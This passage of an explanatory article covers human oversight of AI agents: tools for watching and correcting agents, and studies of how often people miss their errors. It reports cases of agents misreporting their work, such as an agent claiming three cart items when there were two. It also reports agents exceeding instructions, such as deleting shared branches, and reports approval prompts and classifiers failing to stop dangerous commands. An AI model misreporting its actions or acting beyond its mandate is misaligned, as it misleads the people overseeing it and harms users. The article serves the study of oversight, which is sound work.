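# Human oversight of AI agents at work: how much intervention is needed and how to tell whether an edit had an effect

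## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop of an AI agent?

Human oversight of AI agents means having people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system while it carries out a task with some independence. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search the web, edit files, log into an account and spend money before anybody looks at its work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe this as a new kind of delegation, because the user hands over both the task and the judgment about how to do it. Keeping a person in the loop means that somebody can still step in before the task is finished. Researchers study how much intervention a task needs and whether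 a given correction made any difference.

### Two museum tickets for Saturday

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday. The agent searches for the museum, chooses a site that sells tickets, opens the calendar, clicks a date, fills in a form and pays. The calendar's weeks begin on Monday, but the agent assumes they begin on Sunday, so it clicks the last column, which is Sunday rather than Saturday. Even if the agent does everything else correctly, the tickets will be for the wrong day. This example is adapted from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people check the work of an agent that operates a web browser.

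A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the booking database. Likewise, the outcome of the ticket run is two tickets with a day printed on them, whatever the agent writes in its closing message.

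A step is one action by the agent and its result, such as a click on a date and the page that then loads. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the cycle formally. The model receives a context containing all the messages so far and generates a response, which may include a tool call. The environment returns a result, which is added to the context for the next step. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, passes these messages back and forth.

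The state is everything the agent's next action depends on: the message history, its tools, and the files or pages it is working on. After the wrong click, the state includes a web page with Sunday selected and possibly a note by the agent that it selected Saturday. The form, the payment and the final report all depend on this state, so one early mistake can persist through a long series of competent actions.

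### Why the same task can end differently

The same agent with the same instruction may buy Saturday tickets in one run and Sunday tickets in the next. A language model writes piece by piece, computing probabilities for what could come next, and most systems then choose at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely continuation, which would make two runs identical, but in practice they aren't. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers process requests in batches. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, point out that timeouts and pages that fail to load can also change a web agent's result, regardless of what the agent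 decides.

Small differences between runs grow because the result of each step feeds into the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and led to different solutions. One agent, built on an open model that is small by today's standards, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. So in a typical set of five attempts, it solved about 37% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

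An AI agent can vary between runs in the path it takes and the resources it uses, as well as in whether it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats these as separate matters. In a small example from *AgentCgroup* (2026), three runs of one coding task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

Results for some tasks hardly vary between runs. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 model-task pairings gave the same result in every run, and most of the variation came from a few timing-sensitive tasks. That figure is weak evidence of reliability, because a task that a model fails every time counts as consistent. *ARIA* (2026), on an agent that tests infotainment systems, reports similar unevenness on a much smaller scale. Of six scenarios, each run five times, three always ended the same way and one ended in all three possible ways.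 Most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines which parts of an agent's run change when it repeats a task. Six models, all now old, did each of 19 office-style tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the models. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less consistent in the details they filled in, such as dates and search terms, at 0.69. Similarity in these details was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones.

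In Yagubyan's data, variation in the details did little harm on average, while failures were associated with variation in which tools the agent chose and in what order. The ticket run is an exception, because the agent can search, select, fill in and pay in the right order and still get wrong the one detail the user cares about.

Variation between runs matters to anyone who relies on an agent repeatedly. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A user who has watched an agent make one good purchase still knows little about how the next one will go.

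### Ways of stepping in

An intervention is anything a person or an automatic overseer does during a run to change its course. At least seven kinds are possible in the ticket run.

| Intervention | In the ticket run | What it does to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Before paying, the agent shows the order and waits. The user sees "Sunday" and refuses. | A yes lets the run continue. A no blocks the action, and the agent must try something else. |
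| Answering a question | The agent asks whether the user prefers a morning or an afternoon slot. | It adds information that only the user has. |
| Editing the plan | The user changes "find the cheapest seller" to "use the museum's own site". | It redirects every later step that follows the plan. |
| Editing a message | The user replaces the note "Saturday selected" with "Sunday selected by mistake, choose Saturday". | It changes the text the agent works from. |
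| Taking over | The user clicks Saturday in the browser and hands control back. | It changes the page, though the agent's own notes may still be wrong. |
| Stopping | The user ends the run before the payment. | It prevents further actions and leaves the task unfinished. |
| Going back | The user restores the run to the moment before the calendar opened and lets the agent continue. | It removes the wrong click, and all that followed, from the state. |

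An edit is an intervention that changes the text or data the agent works from, such as its plan, a message or the result of a tool. Other interventions, such as clicking the stop button, leave that text and data unchanged.

Going back to an earlier state restores the messages and perhaps the web page, but it does not undo a payment. If the museum has already charged the card, a user who goes back and lets the agent buy Saturday tickets ends up with four tickets.

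Products differ in which of these moves they offer and in what happens when the user does nothing. Under approval of each action, the agent waits for a person's permission before it acts, so it won't make a purchase while the user is away. Under supervision with the power to interrupt, the agent continues by default while a person watches or checks in occasionally and can step in at any moment, so it would make the same purchase in the user's absence.

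Approving each action may well be safer for a short task, but Anthropic acknowledges that when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated prompts become a source of friction and users sometimes tune them out. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that reduces the number of prompts by letting the user review and approve a whole plan at the start and still intervene at any point afterwards. Reviewing the plan would not have caught the museum error, because the plan ("select Saturday, then pay") was correct and the agent went wrong in carrying it out. Passi and Singh call the gap between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and checking the plan covers only part of it.

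Users can also mix the two arrangements, for instance by letting an agent read their calendar freely but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. Their habits seem to shift with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users checked individual actions less and interrupted more. This fits a move from approval towards supervision, although we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether they came at the right moments.

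A person needs more than a stop button to supervise an agent. Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene usefully only if they know enough about what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of its work, and have real control over it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise point out that a user has to notice an error, such as a wrong day, before correcting it.

### Why keep a person there at all

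The obvious reason to keep a person in the loop is that agents make mistakes, some of which do not show in the result. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By luck, the result fell within the accepted range, and only a review of the procedure exposed the shortcut. Passi and Singh expect such failures to become rarer as agents improve, but not to disappear. They add that rare failures are harder to notice because users grow complacent.

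Other reasons to keep a person in the loop would remain even if agents stopped making mistakes. A user may prefer the museum's official site to a reseller but not have thought to say so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people's idea of a correct result changed while the agent worked, so they could not have given the agent full instructions at the start. Some actions, like the payment, are hard to undo, so checking them beforehand is more useful than any review afterwards.

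Accountability is a more contested reason for keeping a person in the loop. Organisations want someone to answer for what the agent did, and the person who approved a payment seems to fit that role. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control". Passi and Singh object that this makes the user the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. They use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped, and they want builders and employers to share the responsibility. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, because a person who could not have seen an error is a poor safeguard against it, even when the record clearly shows that they clicked "allow".

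Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full, requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system's overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is closer to supervising the system than to approving each action, though the article also requires two people to check certain biometric identifications. The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include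 employment, education and credit assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards among its reasons, amended the Act in July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys museum tickets would ordinarily fall outside both groups.

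### What would have happened anyway

In the calendar example, the user sees the agent click Sunday, types "Saturday, not Sunday", and a few minutes later has two tickets for Saturday. The correction may have caused the change, but the agent might also have read the order summary before paying, noticed the wrong day and fixed it without help. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the correction if everything else had been the same. The user never observes it, because this run included the correction.

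An agent can act differently each time it runs, so the outcome without a correction usually varies too. After the wrong click, the agent might have fixed the day itself in some runs and bought Sunday tickets in others. The correction prevented a wrong purchase if the agent would nearly always have bought Sunday tickets, but changed almost nothing if it would nearly always have fixed the day, even though the correction was accurate and the user ends up with the same two tickets in both cases. A correction can also do harm, for example if it makes the agent restart the search and end up buying from a reseller.

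How much intervention a task needs depends partly on the same unknown, which is how the run would go without it. Checking every click doesn't improve a run that would have gone well anyway, but if the run was going to fail, a user who looks away pays for the wrong day. The need for intervention also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A bad search query wastes a few seconds and the agent can try another, so hardly anyone would want to approve it. The payment may be worth checking even if the agent gets the day wrong only one time in fifty.

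## How can a person watch and correct an agent while it works?

Between late 2024 and early 2026, researchers published at least six prototypes that let a person watch and correct an agent while it works. Four are for people who use agents on the web, in documents or in spreadsheets. The other two are debuggers for developers who want to find out why an agent failed and what would have prevented it. The user studies are small. The largest had 16 participants, and one tool's only users were three of its own authors.

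### Editing the plan before the agent starts

A person can first correct an agent after it has written a plan and before it acts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source web interface from Microsoft Research in which a lead agent writes the plan and hands its steps to other agents that browse, write code or read files. The plan is a list of steps in ordinary English. The user can rewrite a step, ask for changes in a message or have the whole plan regenerated, and the agents wait until the user accepts it. For example, if the plan for finding a Surface laptop charger is to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one can change that step.

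Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran. Plans this short are quick to read, but too short to reveal many mistakes.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, with no comparison group. Each had three errands running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Most found the system easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. Participants often edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences, but some of their changes had no effect. One participant complained that the system "seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". So a user who edits the plan still has to check whether the agent follows it.

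### Giving permission and taking over

Once the user accepts the plan, Magentic-UI shows the agent's actions as text on one side of the screen and the browser it controls on the other. It asks for approval before some actions, based on how the developer has labeled each type in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so it always needs approval. Scrolling is labeled never irreversible, so it goes ahead without a prompt. Clicking a button is labeled possibly irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user. In the ticket run, the click on Sunday would probably go through unnoticed, and the payment would bring up a prompt.

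Participants agreed more about the payment than about smaller actions. Half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no, because refusing an action doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

The user can also pause the agent and work in its browser directly, for instance to choose a different date. The interface then prompts them to describe the change to the agent. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. Its Chrome extension records what the person clicks and types during a takeover. A language model translates the recording into the same terms as the agent's own actions and removes irrelevant clicks. When the person presses "resume", the agent continues from a history that includes the correction.

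CowPilot also handles permission differently. Before each action, it highlights the part of the page that the agent is about to use and explains why. It then waits for up to five seconds and carries out the action unless the person objects. A user could stop the click on Sunday only if they were watching during that time.

### How much human help adds

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks such as finding an order or a forum post. Three of them played the user, and the figures are averages over their attempts.

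| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

Human help doubled GPT-4o's success rate, but the person could do nearly all of these tasks alone. The pair's 6-point lead over the person alone amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. The agent more clearly reduced the person's work, from ten steps per task to about one. That count excludes the time spent watching the agent, which adds up to half a minute per task, at up to five seconds for each of about six actions. With the much smaller Llama model, the person did almost half of the steps, and the pair succeeded less often than the person alone.

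Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help improves Magentic-UI's accuracy, with a language model playing the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation, Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. With help, it answered 42.6% correctly when the simulated user ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but could see a solution plan written by a human. The agents asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks in the first setup and 10% in the second, but the simulated user also commented on every plan.

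Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any moment and not only when asked. That seems optimistic, since few people who delegate a task already have a written solution to it. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agents produced none, which happened in 18% of the tasks when it had the solution plan. Part of the 21.6-point gain may come from these answers rather than from better work by the agents.

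Both experiments used agents running on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the CowPilot test also used a weaker Llama model. A stronger agent fails less often and leaves less for a person to fix, so the gains may be smaller with current systems.

### Planning and working in turns

A plan may no longer make sense once the first results arrive. Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for scientists that lets the user keep changing the plan as the work proceeds. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, the agent proposes several plans, and the chosen plan becomes a bulleted list in the document. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the researcher.

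The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time. If a step searches for papers, the results appear in a sidebar, where the researcher can remove irrelevant papers and add ones the agent missed. The next step works from the corrected list. When an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa deletes them and writes new ones.

Sixteen doctoral students and postdocs each did one task from their own research in Cocoa and another in an ordinary chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window. They also spent less of the session just inspecting output (33.6% against 54.1%) and more of it changing that output. Ratings of ease of use and of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. The study had no independent measure of quality,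 so it doesn't show whether the steering produced better research.

In these sessions, participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the work for themselves, including running experiments, developing arguments and formulating the main idea. A short laboratory session may therefore understate how much people want to do themselves.

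### One spreadsheet step at a time

Errors in a spreadsheet are easy to miss because a cell displays a number and hides the formula behind it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, a Microsoft Excel add-in in which the agent pauses after each meaningful step. In a formative study to inform its design, eight people worked out restocking orders for a food warehouse with a simpler version of the tool. They could correct any single step, but five hesitated because they couldn't predict what a correction would change further down and had no way to undo it.

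Before Pista starts work on a spreadsheet, it shows the user an outline and a list of decisions they may want to change, such as how to treat missing values. It then stops whenever the agent alters data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. They can ask a question, type a correction or continue. If a correction affects later steps, the agent redoes those steps on a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can switch between the two versions.

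Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, then did one finance task with Pista and one with the same agent without these features. Each task took up to 15 minutes and had five scored parts.

| Measure (average) | Pista | Same agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Parts completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |
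| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The clearest gains were shorter instructions and richer explanations. The difference in the number of problems detected was small, and the count includes problems the tool itself flagged. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but they base this mainly on interviews with participants. Participants understood the agent better but did not produce noticeably better spreadsheets.

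Participants also trusted Pista more, which is a mixed result because success rates were nearly equal. One said that, because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Fifteen of the sixteen used the branches, but only six opened the view of the underlying formulas, where a spreadsheet error would usually be.

### Going back and rewriting a message

Developers often look for an error only after the run has failed. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who build teams of agents that send each other messages. To find out what had gone wrong, they read saved logs of 50 to 100 messages or more. To try a fix, the developers had to restart the whole run and wait for it to reach the same point, where the error might not recur.

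AGDebugger, the tool that came out of these interviews, lets a developer pause the agents or have them process one message at a time. The developer can also go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. To make this possible, the tool saves an approximate copy of the agents' state before every message. For a browsing agent, it saves the page address and the scroll position. The original run stays available, and an overview shows the new run beside it in a second column.

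Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed runs. In one, the agents had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and report his number of at bats. They exchanged 71 messages totaling more than 6,000 words and gave the wrong number. The other run had 90 messages. Six people first had 15 minutes to search each run for errors, and they read for about 10 minutes before trying an edit.

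Eight other people then received a list of the errors found and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They edited 24 messages between them, and Epperson and colleagues sorted the edits into three kinds:

- **More specific instructions (14 edits).** The lead agent had told the browsing agent to find the player with the most walks and report his at bats. One participant told it to sort the table by walks and read off the first row.
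- **A simpler task (5 edits).** Another participant deleted the second half of that instruction, so that the agent only had to identify the player.
- **A changed plan (5 edits).** A third suggested looking for a Python library with baseball statistics, since searching the website had failed.

Only two of the eight reached the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits have less influence because the agent is also responding to a long history of earlier messages, though two successes are too few to establish this. Other edits failed because they asked for something the agent couldn't do. For example, the browsing agent handled one task per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites did not work.

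Participants nevertheless rated going back and editing at 4.9 out of 5, the highest score of any feature. They valued what they learned about the agents from doing so, even when the answer stayed wrong.

### Stopping at every call

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) applies the methods of an ordinary software debugger to agents that write code. By default, it sets breakpoints, where the agent halts so that a developer can inspect it, before and after every call to the language model and every use of a tool. There the developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's output, then advance by a single event or let the agent run on. AgentStepper summarizes each event in one sentence and records how the code changed after each tool call. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code for each.

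Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in the evaluation. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read raw logs in a standard code editor. The two groups scored almost the same on 14 questions about what an agent had done (67% with the tool and 64% without). The difference was larger when they looked for bugs in the agents' own software, where participants found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 without it. The group using AgentStepper also reported much less frustration, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 for the other group.

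In one of the bugs, the agent issued a command to change a file and received a message that the change had succeeded, but the file was still the same. This was hard to discover from the log but easy to spot in the history of code changes.

Hutter and Pradel report that people using AgentStepper were significantly more likely to find each of the two bugs, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. For each bug, three of five people found it with the tool and one of six without. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the tool made no difference. Participants worked on finished runs loaded into the tool, so the study tested how well AgentStepper helps people read a run and did not test live editing.

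### Early corrections, reading and records

The six tools differ in how early a person can correct an error, how much the person has to read, and what remains of an edit afterwards.

| Tool | Earliest correction | What the person reads | Record of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | In the plan, before any action | A short plan, then the agents' messages and screenshots | The stored conversation |
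| CowPilot | Just before any action | One highlighted element and a brief explanation at every step | The person's actions, in the same history as the agent's |
| Cocoa | In the plan, before any action | The plan and the output of each step | The edited plan, without the steps that Cocoa replaced |
| Pista | In the list of decisions, before any action | An explanation and a formula at each stop | The original and edited versions, as branches |
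| AGDebugger | At any message, though often after the run has failed | The messages between the agents | The original and edited runs, side by side |
| AgentStepper | Before any call to the model or a tool | One-sentence summaries, with full details on request | A log of events and a history of code changes |

Being able to correct an agent early helps only if the error is already visible. In the ticket run, the plan is correct, so editing it would not help. CowPilot would show the wrong date before the click, but the user would have to watch every other click as well. An approval prompt at the payment comes later but requires much less attention, since the user only has to check one order. The agent would then have to go back and fill in the form again, but for ordinary purchases that seems worth the attention saved.

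Reading is a bigger burden for developers, who may have to read thousands of words before they know what to edit. Summaries shorten the reading but can leave out important details. People may miss an error even in a short record, a problem Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined in three studies with Magentic-UI.

Only Pista and AGDebugger are designed to keep the original run next to the edited one. Among users of the other tools, four of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, and some Cocoa users wanted to keep the steps that the system had replaced. Keeping both runs lets a person see how they differ, but not whether the edit caused the difference, since two runs can differ even without an edit. Epperson and colleagues list "Did my edit actually work?" among the open problems of their tool, and their participants often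 couldn't tell.

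## Do people notice the errors they are asked to catch?

In experiments, people often fail to notice an agent's errors, but developers still rely on people to catch them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depend mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

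### Wrong results in ordinary errands

The first study used the three Magentic-UI errands: the pizza, the tuna recipes and the aquarium prices, where the question was how much a family would save with annual passes. The researchers counted how often the person and the agent together got a wrong result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Errand | Wrong results | A typical error |
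|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1 of 9 | The agent reported adding three items to the cart, but the cart held two. |
| Tuna recipes | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer recipes. |
| Aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. |

Some participants noticed a problem and still got a wrong result. The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium runs. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

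The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because of a question from Magentic-UI. The researchers did not count default choices like this one as errors unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have been higher.

### Three shorter displays

Participants found the full record of a run long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

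- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

For the museum tickets, a flowchart would show the agent searching, choosing a date, filling in the form and paying. A specification would require the tickets to be for Saturday.

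Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge finished runs. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six answers out of 23. Each display also had its own questions, so participants may have done better with the specification partly because its errors were easier to find. They spent the most time on the specification and went back to the full record more often than with the other two displays.

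### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist, the assumptions and the full record in one interface. Clicking a requirement showed the text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half the runs had wrong answers, and participants had about five minutes per run.

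Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. The result is then reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For example, participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The gap is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62, which gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

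| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

All three intervals are wide because there were so few participants. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain in speed, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The calculations for time and confidence also treat the answers as independent, although the same person may have given several of them.

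The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. Based on a calculation from the published averages, both came from participants accepting right answers they might otherwise have rejected. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new interface therefore seems to have helped people find errors sooner without helping them find more. Participants were free to redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

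### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer, as in the ticket run. A flowchart makes such a mistake easier to miss because it shows the type of each action but not its details.

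Leaving out the agent's process also causes problems. Some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken, and several felt lost when a display gave them only requirements and screenshots.

A record of actions also leaves out what the agent didn't do, so participants couldn't tell whether it had overlooked a better source. They often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

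The researchers suspect that the checklist's green check marks also made participants more confident. Some of that confidence may have been false. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. In the ticket run, the agent's mistaken note "Saturday selected" would put a green check mark next to the one requirement it had failed.

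### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run the code, which might help them notice more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail. In the other two, its code passed the tests but broke one of the requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

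Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

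A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Immediately after a task with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also did better in the second half of the session (51%, compared with 28% in the first half), after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. The improvement may come from the feedback or from practice.

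### One dangerous command

Approval prompts require a narrower judgment, because the person assesses only one action, before it happens. The largest test of this judgment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

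Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model (the classifier) decides whether each action may go ahead. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed, and the other 110 got past both. A person who reviewed everything the classifier allowed, with the same level of attention as the testers, would therefore have added very little.

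The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. The drop may also have occurred partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through them fastest.

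Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies problems with user review in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a script named `setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A click on "Pay", for instance, is a mistake if the agent selected the wrong date several steps earlier.

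People caught far more in a study with clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Participants who had to approve or block each action themselves blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested. The plain language may have helped, but the sessions were also short, and seven of the 18 actions were unwanted. People probably find it easier to stay alert for something that happens every few prompts than for something that happens once.

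People who saw fewer prompts were not stricter. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. When an unwanted action reached them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the rules also determined which actions each person saw.

### Limits of Anthropic's comparison

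Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the study, along with lower rates of serious unintended harm in real sessions, to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would not have damaged their own code. Developers with a real project to protect might check more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

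The swapped prompt was also unrelated to what the agent had been doing. This probably made the task easier for the classifier, which checks whether the user's request covers each action. Real mistakes are often closer to the request. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent might also try to delete the ones on the shared server.

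The classifier did worse on real cases of this kind. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, according to Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous cases.

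A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It gives no false alarm rate for the testers.

The study is good evidence that people clicking through prompts miss dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about what careful reviewers could catch. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

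### Approving commands and rejecting plans

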